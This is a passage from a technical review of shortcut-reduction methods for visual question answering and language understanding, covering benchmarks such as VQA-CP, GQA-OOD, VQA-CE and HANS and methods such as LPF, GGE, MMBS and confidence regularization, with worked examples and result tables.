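Results on "other" questions are more encouraging. When trained on these alone, UpDn with λ = 4 gains 2.0 points OOD and loses 2.3 ID. Unshuffling, which treats subsets of the training data as different environments, raises OOD accuracy from its own baseline's 43.33% to 48.06% and loses only 0.8 points ID. Gradient supervision, which learns from counterfactual examples, gains about 1.4 points both ID and OOD over the same baseline. Blind guessing can't produce these gains, though they are much smaller than the headline ones.

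### The recommended protocol

Teney, Kafle and colleagues still consider VQA-CP useful and make these recommendations:

- Measure ID and OOD accuracy on the same trained model, with 8,000 held-out training questions as the ID test.
- Base the analysis on "other" questions. Training on these alone is acceptable and roughly halves the training time.
- Tune the baselines as carefully as the new method, and check that the effect of a regularizer grows with its weight.
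- Average small improvements over several random seeds.

For new benchmarks, they recommend using several training and test splits, with shifts of different kinds and strengths, and reporting results for each split separately instead of giving one overall score.

Later papers have only partly followed this advice. Niu and Zhang tested on 8,000 held-out questions, and their results showed the over-correction in CF-VQA and CSS. But their main comparison still uses a copy retrained on VQA v2. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* by Ma and colleagues also ranks methods published up to 2023 by their scores on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2. In *Adaptive Loose Optimization*, Ma and colleagues say that they tuned their settings on the VQA-CP test set, as earlier papers had done, because VQA-CP has no validation set.

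### Visual grounding with random cues

A higher VQA-CP score can also be misleading when there is a plausible explanation for why a method raises it. HINT and SCR are meant to improve visual grounding, the use of the relevant part of the image. Both measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to each image region by taking the gradient with respect to the region's features. HINT trains the network so that its ranking of regions by sensitivity matches the ranking in human attention maps. SCR uses written human explanations to find the important regions, and penalizes the network if the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. It also penalizes wrong answers that are too sensitive to the most important region.

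Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with bad cues. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so the network learned to look at irrelevant regions. In another they drew new random scores in every pass through the data. The results are averages over five runs:

| Fine-tuning of UpDn | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
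|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Zero targets on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The quality of the cues makes almost no difference to the OOD score. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, and the original and any version with bad cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions. Human cues improved grounding somewhat, but the most sensitive region was one of the three most important in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

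Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gain comes from regularization, meaning that the training makes the network fit the training data less closely and so forget some of its priors. To test this, they replaced the cues with a second loss that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero:

L = BCE(P, y) + BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, P holds the predicted scores, and y holds the targets. Applying the second term to a fixed 1% of the data was enough to score 48.9%. This result doesn't follow from the formula alone. In a network that recognizes only the question type, applying the term to every question would halve each answer's probability and leave the ranking unchanged. Forgetting is a hypothesis that fits the lower training accuracy, but the exact mechanism is unknown.

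Another possible cause is the choice of questions used for fine-tuning. Human attention maps exist for only part of the training set, and Teney, Kafle and colleagues note that the answers in this part are distributed more like those in the test set. Fine-tuning on these questions could therefore help regardless of the cues. But using zero targets on the full dataset still gives 48.2%, so this difference in answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

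### Transfer to GQA-OOD

A method that reduces reliance on language priors generally should also improve results on other tests of that reliance, such as GQA-OOD. Ma and colleagues ran RUBi and two forms of CF-VQA on both benchmarks. Here, "variant" means the CF-VQA form without the image-only branch.

| Model | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD test, all | GQA-OOD test, tail | GQA-OOD validation, tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
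| S-MRL | 37.09 | 46.32 | 41.67 | 42.97 |
| S-MRL, RUBi | 47.61 | 46.78 | 42.52 | 42.57 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA | 55.42 | 44.28 | 41.20 | 39.59 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA variant | 54.04 | 39.34 | 35.09 | 35.83 |
| UpDn | 38.04 | 47.75 | 42.62 | 44.59 |
| UpDn, RUBi | 39.57 | 48.03 | 42.24 | 45.01 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA | 54.02 | 45.24 | 41.11 | 41.34 |
| UpDn, CF-VQA variant | 37.59 | 48.03 | 44.21 | 45.12 |

With S-MRL, the CF-VQA variant gains 17 points on VQA-CP v2 and loses 7 on the GQA-OOD test set. With UpDn, it gains nothing on VQA-CP v2 but has the highest tail accuracy in the table.

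The test set has only 1,063 tail questions, so each tail score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues also trained every model with a single seed, so small differences between these scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The validation set has 16 times as many tail questions. On it, no method beats its baseline by more than about half a point, and both forms of CF-VQA score several points below the baseline with S-MRL.

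With S-MRL, the variant loses about seven points on both the head and the tail. Over-correction can't easily explain this, because a model that favors rare answers should do better on the tail and worse on the head. The variant seems to answer GQA questions less well in general, perhaps because its training gave it too little signal.

Kervadec and colleagues tested several bias-reduction methods when they introduced the benchmark. None improved tail accuracy, according to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023).

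### VQA-CE and VQA-VS

GQA-OOD still tests only priors tied to the question. A model can also learn to answer from combinations of question words and objects in the image. In VQA v2, for example, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is almost always "tennis". In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched the training set for such rules and built a test, VQA-CE, from the questions where the rules give the wrong answer.

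They reduced each training example to a list of the words in its question, the objects that a detector found in its image, and its answer. A standard algorithm then found the combinations of these items that occur in about eight or more examples. Each combination that included an answer became a rule that predicts that answer whenever the other items are present. They removed redundant rules and rules that were right for less than 30% of the matching training examples.

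This left about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest use both. The racket rule is right for 98% of the 667 training questions it matches and 99% of the 291 in the validation set. It fails on a question about the sport field in the background of a photograph, where the answer is "soccer" although a racket is visible.

The VQA-CE test questions are the validation questions that shortcut rules can't answer correctly. Models trained on VQA v2 can be evaluated on them without retraining, so the test measures reliance on shortcuts present in the original data. Dancette and colleagues found that models were much less accurate on these counterexamples. Most debiasing methods didn't significantly improve accuracy on the counterexamples, and they often lowered it on the full validation set.

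The VQA-CE scores in Ma and colleagues' survey show the second effect: 63.52% for UpDn, 61.15% for LMH and 53.55% for CSS. UpDn's score is almost the same as its usual accuracy on VQA v2, so these figures appear to measure accuracy on the whole validation set, not just on the counterexamples.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduces VQA-VS, which has separate tests for shortcuts in the question (such as the question type), in the image (such as a pair of key objects) and in both together (such as a keyword with a key object). It also includes an in-distribution test. In the survey's list, UpDn scores 46.80% on VQA-VS, the debiasing method LMH scores 45.85%, and two other debiasing methods score no higher than LMH. LXMERT, the pretrained Transformer, scores 53.70% without debiasing.

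### Measuring reliance on a named feature

In extractive question answering, researchers often test a model's robustness on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. But both datasets may contain the same shortcut, and a model can then score well on the second by using the shortcut more. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2024) therefore measures directly how much models rely on individual features.

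Their procedure assigns each test question a number, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and uses a threshold to split the questions into two groups. They drew 800 questions from each group, measured the model's exact-match score, and repeated this 100 times to get a 95% interval for each group. The model's prediction bias is the gap between the two intervals, or zero if they overlap. For example, if the intervals are 80 to 84 and 70 to 75, the prediction bias is 5. They chose the threshold that gives the largest gap.

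A gap can also arise because one group of questions is harder. SQuAD's development questions have answers from several annotators, so Mikula and colleagues measured the same gaps for people by scoring the annotators against each other. For answer length, BERT has a gap of 12.5 points and people have a gap of 13.6, so BERT's gap probably doesn't indicate a shortcut. For the distance to a question word, BERT's gap is 8.6 points and people's is 0.3. For the answer's sentence position, BERT trained on all of SQuAD has no gap, which agrees with Ko and colleagues' results.

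They then trained BERT with three debiasing methods, each applied separately to six features. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. Confidence regularization, from Utama and colleagues, uses less confident targets. The out-of-distribution tests were NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, for which annotators wrote questions to fool a model.

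| Training of BERT on SQuAD | Average prediction bias | Average change in OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| LMH | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | +2.33 |

The only method that improves OOD scores barely reduces prediction bias, and OOD scores are worst for the method that reduces bias most. Confidence regularization applied to word distance raised F1 on NaturalQuestions by 7.5 points, even though prediction bias for that feature grew from 8.6 to 9.7. Mikula and colleagues conclude that reduced reliance on features like word distance can't explain the OOD gains, and that the datasets probably share some of the same shortcuts.

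To check this, they trained RoBERTa on each dataset and measured its prediction bias on SQuAD. The average bias was 2.8 points after training on SQuAD, 2.5 after NaturalQuestions and 9.0 after TriviaQA. The TriviaQA figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most of it comes from a 43.2-point gap for answer length, which may only reflect TriviaQA's short answers.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. LMH cut the gap for answer length from 12.5 points to 0.9, far below the human gap, but accuracy on the harder group rose only from 69.0 to 70.4. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from lower accuracy on the easier group. For this reason, Mikula and colleagues report accuracy on the harder group alongside the gap. Their results may understate how well LMH works, because they tuned its settings on word distance and used those settings for every feature.

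### Limits of the harmonic mean

Even when the ID and OOD scores are sound, combining them requires deciding how much weight to give each. The harmonic mean sets these weights by formula. For an ID score a and an OOD score b, its derivatives with respect to a and b are 2b²/(a + b)² and 2a²/(a + b)², so one OOD point counts as much as (a/b)² ID points. That is 2.5 points for UpDn on VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2, but only 1.2 for S-MRL on GQA-OOD, where it scores 46.32 overall and 41.67 on the tail. The relative weight of an OOD point depends on the ratio of the two scores, so a harder OOD test increases it.

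For someone who wants to use the model, the price should depend on how often the shift will occur. If a share s of future questions comes from the shifted distribution, the expected accuracy is

(1 − s)a + sb

and one OOD point is worth s/(1 − s) ID points. The harmonic mean prices UpDn's points as if s were 72%, and LMH's as if it were 54%. With the published scores, LMH has the higher expected accuracy only if s is above 37%. Below that, UpDn is the better choice despite its lower harmonic mean. And this assumes that the future shift resembles VQA-CP's near-reversal of the answer frequencies, which few real changes would.

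Any fault in the scores also affects their harmonic mean. When the ID scores come from retrained copies, the random-image regularizer has a harmonic mean of 54.89 at λ = 5 and 56.29 at λ = 12, which makes the stronger setting look better. That advantage disappears if the ID scores come from the same copies as the OOD scores, because the values are then 54.92 and 54.80.

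## Loss functions that weight each example by its bias

LMH leaves almost no gradient on the training examples that the shortcut answers correctly, which is one reason its ID accuracy falls. Several later VQA methods instead assign an explicit weight, margin or target to each example or answer, so that biased examples count for less but still contribute to training. But too strong a weight can reverse the answer frequencies instead of balancing them.

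### Language-Prior Feedback

Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021), in *LPF*, take the weight from a question-only branch that they train alongside the main network. If the branch gives the right answer c a probability of b_c, the main network's loss is

−(1 − b_c)^γ log p_c

With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and with γ = 1 it has the same form as the simple reweighting that Clark and colleagues tested. Here, though, b_c comes from the whole question instead of the question type, and it changes as the branch learns. As in RUBi, the branch's own loss does not update the shared question encoder, and testing uses only the main network.

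Take two color questions for which the main network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. The answer to one is the common "white", and the answer to the other is the rarer "red":

| Right answer | b_c | Ordinary loss | Loss with γ = 1 | Loss with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

With the earlier frequencies of 80% white, 10% red and 10% blue, white examples still carry 47% of the total weight at γ = 1, as in simple reweighting, but only 0.2% at γ = 5. Above a γ of about 1.4, white examples carry less weight than either red or blue ones, so a network that recognizes only the opening words would do best to answer "red" or "blue", which reverses the prior.

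Focal loss, a method from object detection, has the same formula but uses the main network's own probability p_c in place of b_c. It therefore reduces the weight of any example the main network already predicts well, whether the prediction relies on the prior or the image. Early in training the two methods' weights may be similar, because the main network has learned little besides the prior, but they diverge once it starts to use the image. Suppose the main network recognizes a red object and gives "red" a probability of 0.9, while the question-only branch gives it 0.1. Focal loss multiplies the loss on this example by 0.1, even though the network used the image to answer correctly. Language-Prior Feedback multiplies it by 0.9.

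Liang and colleagues compared these weights on UpDn. They also tried a version that takes b_c from the answer frequencies for the question type:

| Source of the weight | γ | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 63.48 |
| Main network (focal loss) | 1 | 38.52 | 42.38 | 12.38 | 43.67 | – |
| Question-type frequencies | 1 | 40.04 | 44.81 | 11.73 | 45.31 | – |
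| Question-only branch | 1 | 51.57 | 87.33 | 12.25 | 43.61 | 62.63 |
| Question-only branch | 5 | 55.34 | 88.61 | 23.78 | 46.57 | 55.01 |

Replacing fixed frequencies with the learned branch makes a difference of more than 11 points. One likely reason is that the branch takes the whole question as input and can give the training answers much higher probabilities than the frequencies do, so the same γ removes more of those answers' weight.

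At γ = 1, the method gains 12 points OOD and loses less than one point ID. Almost all of the gain is on yes/no questions, though, where inverted guessing already scores 83.25%. The small ID loss was also measured on a copy trained on VQA v2, which has little yes/no prior to reverse. Raising γ from 1 to 5 adds 3.8 points OOD but lowers ID accuracy by 7.6 points, so the harmonic mean falls from 56.6 to 55.2. At γ = 5, accuracy on the yes/no questions of VQA v2 is 64.87%, slightly below the 65.55% for random answers. Liang and colleagues say that γ controls the trade-off, but they don't explain how they chose 1 and 5.

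### Weights from answer counts

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, treat the language prior as a case of class imbalance, in which a classifier neglects classes with few training examples. Their weights come straight from the training data, with no question-only branch. If f_k is the share of questions of a given type with answer k, the weight on answer k is

μ_k = (1 − f_k) / f_k

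In their example, "2" is the answer to 80% of the "How many" questions and "4" is the answer to 4%. Questions answered "2" get a weight of 0.25, and those answered "4" get a weight of 24.

The total weight on an answer is its frequency times μ_k, or 1 − f_k, so the most common answer gets the least weight rather than an equal share. For the three colors, white would have 10% of the total, and red and blue 45% each. Guo and colleagues found that large weights made training unstable, so they replace μ_k with log(1 + exp μ_k) and cap it at 100. This raises the weight on each white example from 0.25 to 0.83 and barely changes the others, so white has 27% of the total and red and blue have 37% each.

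They combine the weights with an answer mask, a small module that learns which answers belong to a question type, so that "yes" is an unlikely reply to "How many". The results below use both parts, except that LXMERT has no mask:

| Network | VQA-CP v2, baseline | VQA-CP v2, re-scaled | VQA v2, baseline | VQA v2, re-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.80 | 47.09 | 62.07 | 55.50 |
| LMH | 52.15 | 53.26 | 59.07 | 56.81 |
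| LXMERT | 51.78 | 66.40 | 73.06 | 69.76 |

UpDn loses almost as much in-distribution accuracy as it gains out of distribution, and its accuracy on the yes/no questions of VQA v2 drops by 16 points. LXMERT has a much better tradeoff, gaining 14.6 points out of distribution and losing 3.3 in distribution.

The table is for binary cross-entropy, the sigmoid version. With softmax, the weights alone raise UpDn's OOD accuracy from 40.49% to 55.93%, compared with 38.80% to 40.84% for the sigmoid version. This may be because softmax cross-entropy contains only the right answer's term, so a weight on "white" changes how much white examples count against red ones. With binary cross-entropy, the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision about "white" for every question, and μ multiplies the loss for both outcomes. A network that recognizes only the question type would therefore still settle on a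 probability of 0.8 for white, whatever the weight. But this can't be the full explanation, because LXMERT's large gain comes from the sigmoid version. Guo and colleagues give no VQA v2 scores for the softmax version, so whether it lowers in-distribution accuracy is unknown.

Guo and colleagues also tried focal loss on UpDn, and it did far worse than their re-scaling weights on both VQA-CP datasets, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' result. Re-scaling has no setting like γ for trading in-distribution accuracy against out-of-distribution robustness. The main setting left to choose is the dropout rate in the answer mask, and Guo and colleagues compared different rates by test accuracy.

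### A margin that depends on frequency

A margin loss leaves the weights alone and moves the boundary between answers during training. The last layer of a VQA network normally scores answer k by multiplying a feature vector x with a weight vector W_k. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2021), in *AdaVQA*, first scale both vectors to length 1, so the score becomes the cosine of the angle θ_k between them. They then subtract a margin m_k, which is larger for rarer answers, and multiply by a scale s:

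p̂_k ∝ exp(s(cos θ_k − m_k)), with m_k = 1 − f_k

The margin is 0.2 for white and 0.9 for red, so in training a photograph counts as red only if its cosine with red exceeds its cosine with white by more than 0.7. Without margins, any positive difference would be enough.

Suppose two training photographs both have a cosine of 0.5 with red and 0.3 with white, but one shows a red object and the other a white one.

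- For the red object, the margins change the scores to −0.4 for red and 0.1 for white. The prediction is wrong, so the gradient moves the features closer to red.
- For the white object, the scores are the same and "white" is already ahead. The gradient is small if s is large, and the features stay where they are.

The margins are part of the training loss, and the model answers without them at test time, so it would answer "red" for the second photograph. Rare answers become clearly separated from the others, but the model can get examples with a common answer wrong even though training treated them as correct.

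The strength of this effect depends on the scale s. Since the 1 in every margin cancels in the softmax, subtracting m_k is the same as adding s·f_k to each score, much as Bias Product adds log b_k. For white and red the difference is 0.7s, compared with log 8, or 2.1, for Bias Product with the true frequencies. The two are equal at s = 3, but a scale this small would work poorly with 3,000 answers. Even with a cosine of 1 for the right answer and −1 for all the others, the right answer would have a probability of only about 12%, ignoring the margins. Guo and colleagues derive a lower limit for s for this reason. At a larger scale, a network that recognizes only the opening words would learn to score red above white.

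On VQA-CP v2, the adapted margin raised UpDn's accuracy from 40.79% to 54.67%. Fixed margins between 0.1 and 0.9 gave 40.62% to 41.02%, so the gain depends on using the answer frequencies. The gain is largest on number questions, where accuracy rose from 14.07% to 53.81%, only slightly above the 49.30% for inverted guessing. With Counter, a network with a module for counting objects, accuracy rose from 37.67% to 49.90%, but scaling the vectors to length 1 alone gave 49.08%.

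Guo and colleagues report no VQA v2 scores for the margin loss, so it is unknown whether these gains reduce in-distribution accuracy. Besides s, the method has an entropy threshold that exempts question types with the most lopsided answers from margins. Guo and colleagues compare values of s and the threshold by test accuracy.

### Fitting what the bias models leave over

A single bias model may miss part of the shortcut. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, separate two parts, the answer frequencies for a question type and the links between particular questions and answers. Their method, GGE, deals with them in sequence:

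1. The frequencies make a prediction from the question type.
2. A question-only branch learns what the frequencies leave unexplained.
3. The main network learns what both leave unexplained, and it alone answers at test time.

The method is greedy in that it fits the bias models to each example first. It adapts gradient boosting, which adds models one at a time and fits each to the remaining error. Boosting uses all the models for the final prediction, but GGE uses only the last.

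"Unexplained" here means the negative gradient of the loss at the bias models' combined score H. For the right answer, GGE replaces the usual target of 1 with

2 / (1 + exp(2H))

With only the frequencies, H is 0.8 for white and 0.1 for red, so their targets are 0.34 and 0.90. Wrong answers keep a target of zero. In the softmax version, the new target is 1 − b_c and the loss becomes −(1 − b_c) log p_c, which is the Language-Prior Feedback loss at γ = 1. The two methods then differ mainly in the greedy order and the second bias model.

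Which bias models to include has a large effect on both scores for UpDn:

| Bias models | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.89 | 63.79 |
| Frequencies | 48.27 | 62.79 |
| Question-only branch | 44.62 | 62.14 |
| Frequencies, then question-only branch | 57.32 | 59.11 |
| Frequencies, then a branch that also sees the image | 56.33 | 62.03 |
| Frequencies and question-only branch, outputs summed | 35.46 | 56.85 |

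The models in the last row are not trained in greedy order. They all share one loss, and nothing makes the bias models, rather than the main network, learn the biased part, so the main network does worse than the baseline.

The full method gains 17.4 points OOD and loses 4.7 ID. The variant whose branch also takes the image as input seems to offer a better trade-off, losing only 1.8 points ID, but it's less stable. That result comes from updating the models in turn. Updating them together gives 52.86% and 59.00%, and the results table lists the same VQA v2 scores for this version as for another variant, which may be a copying error. With softmax, the full method loses much more ID accuracy, falling from 63.38% to 52.17%, and scores 55.84% OOD.

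Han and colleagues used the model from the last training epoch rather than the one with the highest test score. They also checked whether the gain was just over-correction. In a second training round for each batch, they removed the network's most confident answers from the targets, so that it learned to avoid them. This raised LMH from 52.73% to 58.12% on VQA-CP v2 but cut it from 56.35% to 43.29% on VQA v2. The same treatment lowered both scores for GGE, so GGE, unlike LMH, did not benefit further from crude avoidance of common answers, though it might already be doing some of it.

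Han and colleagues also measured attention. They took the share of right answers for which the network attended to a relevant image region and subtracted the same share for wrong answers. The difference is 3.91 points for UpDn, 10.60 for LMH and 15.27 for GGE. GGE's difference is larger than UpDn's because the share for wrong answers fell from 40.63% to 27.47%. The share for right answers was 44.27% for UpDn and 42.74% for GGE. This is weak evidence that GGE uses the image better, since it is no more likely than UpDn to attend to a relevant region when it answers correctly.

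### Adding a curriculum

Han and colleagues suspected that GGE loses ID accuracy because the targets become too small on examples that the bias models fit easily. In Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, the remedy is to phase the debiasing in. With softmax, the GGE loss splits into ordinary cross-entropy and a correction, b_c log p_c. The new method, GGD, multiplies the correction by a factor λ_t that grows during training:

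−(1 − λ_t b_c) log p_c, with λ_t = sin(πt / 2T)

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The schedule is a curriculum that moves from ordinary training to GGE, so every example counts fully at first and the hard ones dominate later. For a white example with b_c = 0.8, the weight starts at 1, is 0.43 halfway through and ends at 0.2. Its average is about 0.49, roughly two and a half times the constant weight of 0.2. For a red example with b_c = 0.1, the weight falls only from 1 to 0.9.

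The effect is easiest to see on Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, because its designers can choose how often each digit has its usual color. The ID test keeps the training proportion, and the OOD test assigns colors at random. The bias model is a small network that sees only local texture. These are averages over four runs:

| Digits with their usual color in training | ID: baseline | ID: greedy | ID: with curriculum | OOD: baseline | OOD: greedy | OOD: with curriculum |
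|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.76 | 98.69 | 99.64 | 80.11 | 94.22 | 92.30 |
| 99.5% | 99.82 | 98.16 | 99.28 | 58.03 | 91.80 | 84.91 |
| 99.9% | 99.80 | 86.84 | 99.25 | 17.39 | 70.77 | 70.70 |

In the last row, the curriculum recovers 12 points of ID accuracy without reducing OOD accuracy. At 99.5%, it recovers only one point of ID accuracy and loses seven points OOD, because the network has more time to learn the color before the correction takes effect. The 12-point gain is somewhat uncertain because the greedy method's ID score in the last row had a standard deviation of 6.35 points.

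A network that can read the digits can classify them without using the color, so almost all the loss of ID accuracy in this test is avoidable. In VQA, part of the loss is unavoidable, and a curriculum can't restore that part. The curriculum still has a practical advantage over γ. Han and colleagues fix the whole schedule in advance based only on the length of training, so there is no strength setting to tune on the test set.

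### Contrastive learning on biased examples

In *Towards Robust Visual Question Answering*, Si, Liu and colleagues (2022) object to reducing the weight of any biased examples, because these examples also contain information about the image that the network needs. Their method, MMBS, keeps the ordinary answer loss at full strength and adds a second loss that makes the network's representation depend less on the question's opening words.

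It first sorts the examples. Within each question type, it ranks the answers by frequency and labels those at the bottom of the ranking unbiased. The share of answers that get this label is

β × (1 − sigmoid(E − Ē))

where E is the entropy of the answers for this question type, Ē is the average entropy over all types, and β is a setting between 0 and 1. If one answer dominates, the entropy is low and a larger share counts as unbiased. With E one unit below the average, the share is 0.73β, and with E one unit above, it is 0.27β.

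For each biased example, MMBS makes a second version of the question. In yes/no questions it removes the words that define the question type, such as "Does the". In other questions those words carry meaning needed to find the answer, so it shuffles all the words instead. For an unbiased example, it uses the original question unchanged as the second version.

The contrastive loss compares the representation of the original question and image, a, with that of the second version, p, and with those of the other examples in the batch, n_1, n_2 and so on:

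−log [exp(cos(a, p)) / (exp(cos(a, p)) + Σ exp(cos(a, n_b)))]

If there are two other examples, each with a cosine of 0.1, the loss is 1.03 when cos(a, p) is 0.2 and 0.64 when it is 0.9. Training brings the two versions together and moves different examples apart. Since the second version lacks the opening words or their order, the shared representation must come mostly from the rest of the question and the image. A weight α sets the strength of this loss relative to the answer loss.

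| Network | VQA-CP v2, baseline | VQA-CP v2, MMBS | VQA v2, baseline | VQA v2, MMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 48.19 | 63.48 | 63.84 |
| BAN | 37.03 | 47.63 | 63.90 | 64.78 |
| LXMERT | 47.19 | 56.51 | 71.01 | 70.85 |
| LMH | 52.01 | 56.44 | 56.35 | 61.87 |

BAN is another attention-based VQA network. On the three networks without other debiasing, MMBS raises OOD accuracy by about 8 to 11 points and leaves ID accuracy almost unchanged. LXMERT's gain comes nearly all from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 50.55% to 79.83%, while accuracy on "other" questions changed by 0.15 points.

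Part of this gain may come from the test procedure. For these three networks, Si and colleagues also shuffle the question words at test time because this raises OOD accuracy. Peng and colleagues later got a similar gain on yes/no questions just by training LXMERT with the question's ending moved to the front. A network trained without MMBS does much worse on shuffled questions, so shuffling only helps after MMBS training. But the effects of the contrastive loss and of exposure to scrambled questions are hard to separate in these scores.

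The LMH result does not have this problem because it uses questions in their normal order at test time. Adding MMBS to LMH raises accuracy by 4.4 points OOD and 5.5 points ID. Most of the ID gain comes from yes/no questions, where accuracy rises from 65.06% to 75.86%. Compared with plain UpDn, the combination is 16.7 points better OOD and 1.6 points worse ID. Si and colleagues picked the checkpoint by its score on the test set, so the OOD figure is probably somewhat too high.

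## Distillation from biased and debiased predictions

Reweighting and margin methods mostly keep the annotators' answer as the target and change how strongly each example counts. Distillation replaces that target with the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to all the answers, and trains the student model to match them. The most probable answer, such as "white", can then have a target probability of only 0.5, so training does not push the student toward certainty.

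### Flattening the teacher's predictions

Utama and colleagues devised confidence regularization for language tasks with two or three possible labels. They first train a teacher with ordinary cross-entropy and no debiasing, so the teacher learns the shortcut. A separate bias-only model gives the right answer c a probability b_c. The method then flattens the teacher's probabilities p by an amount that depends on b_c:

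T_k = p_k^(1 − b_c) / Σ_j p_j^(1 − b_c)

The student, a fresh copy of the same network, minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ T_k log q_k, where q_k is the student's probability for answer k. If b_c is 0, the target equals the teacher's prediction, and as b_c approaches 1, the target approaches a uniform distribution. The exponent never changes how the answers are ranked. The method has no strength setting to tune, which is useful when there is no validation set for the shifted data.

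In the earlier example, 80% of the color questions have the answer white, 10% red and 10% blue. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 0.90 and each of the others 0.05:

| Right answer | b_c | Target for the right answer | Target for each other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

The gradient on the student's score for answer k is q_k − T_k. If the student gives "white" 0.8 on a question where white is right, the gradient is +0.33, so training lowers its confidence. Weighted cross-entropy never lowers confidence in the right answer, because its gradient on that answer's score is always negative or zero. Averaged over the color questions, the targets are 0.39 for white and 0.305 for each other answer, so a student that recognizes only the opening words would keep a slight preference for white.

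The result depends on the teacher's confidence and the number of possible answers. If the teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.90, the target for a white example is 0.70, and the student keeps much more of the prior. With 3,000 answers and the teacher's remaining 0.10 spread evenly among the wrong ones, the target for the right answer would be only about 0.003. The formula therefore suits tasks with a few labels much better than VQA.

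### Results on language tasks

The main test uses the three-label sentence task with a bias-only model that measures word overlap. Word overlap is a poor guide on HANS, the OOD test, where, for example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". Confidence regularization raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and kept its ID accuracy at 84.3%. (Utama and colleagues report a gain of 7 points, although the scores in their table differ by 8.) Bias Product reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the ID test set.

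They also tested the method on fact checking and on detecting duplicate questions. The OOD test for fact checking is a set of claims whose wording gives no clue to the label, and the one for duplicate questions is PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words.

| Test | Baseline | Learned-Mixin | Bias Product | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, OOD | 61.1 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
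| Fact checking, ID | 85.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Fact checking, OOD (second version) | 64.4 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Question pairs, ID, duplicates | 88.4 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
| Question pairs, ID, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 91.9 | 93.5 | 91.5 |
| PAWS, OOD, duplicates | 96.9 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, OOD, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 51.7 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

The method helps much less on question pairs, where it loses ID accuracy and still misclassifies four out of five non-duplicates in PAWS. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of question pairs, compared with 12% of examples in the sentence task. Most question-pair targets are therefore close to uniform and teach the student little.

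Distillation helps even without flattening. On the sentence task, a student trained on the teacher's unchanged predictions scored 64.4% on HANS, 3.3 points above the baseline. Ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by the flattened probability of its correct answer, gave 65.3%. The full method scored 69.1% and also reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 9.0 to 5.4 on in-distribution data.

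Later papers mostly confirm that confidence regularization offers a good trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on the sentence task. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) tested several debiasing methods without prior knowledge of the shortcut and found that most OOD gains lowered ID accuracy, except with confidence regularization. In a table of published results in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023), confidence regularization has the best average of ID and HANS accuracy. *DBR* (2025) lists a smaller HANS gain for the method, from 62.4% to 67.7%, and an ID loss of 0.6 points.

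### Introspective Distillation

Confidence regularization starts from a biased teacher and makes it less certain. Introspective Distillation, or IntroD, uses a biased and a debiased prediction from the same model. Niu and Zhang developed it for VQA and extractive question answering, and it works in five steps:

1. Train a debiasing method such as LMH or CF-VQA in the usual way. It provides an ID prediction, which includes the shortcut's effect, and an OOD prediction, which leaves that effect out.
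2. For each training example, compute the cross-entropy of both predictions, L_ID and L_OOD.
3. Set the weight of the annotators' label to w = L_ID / (L_ID + L_OOD).
4. Mix the label y with the OOD prediction P_OOD to get the target T = w·y + (1 − w)·P_OOD.
5. Train a student to match this target.

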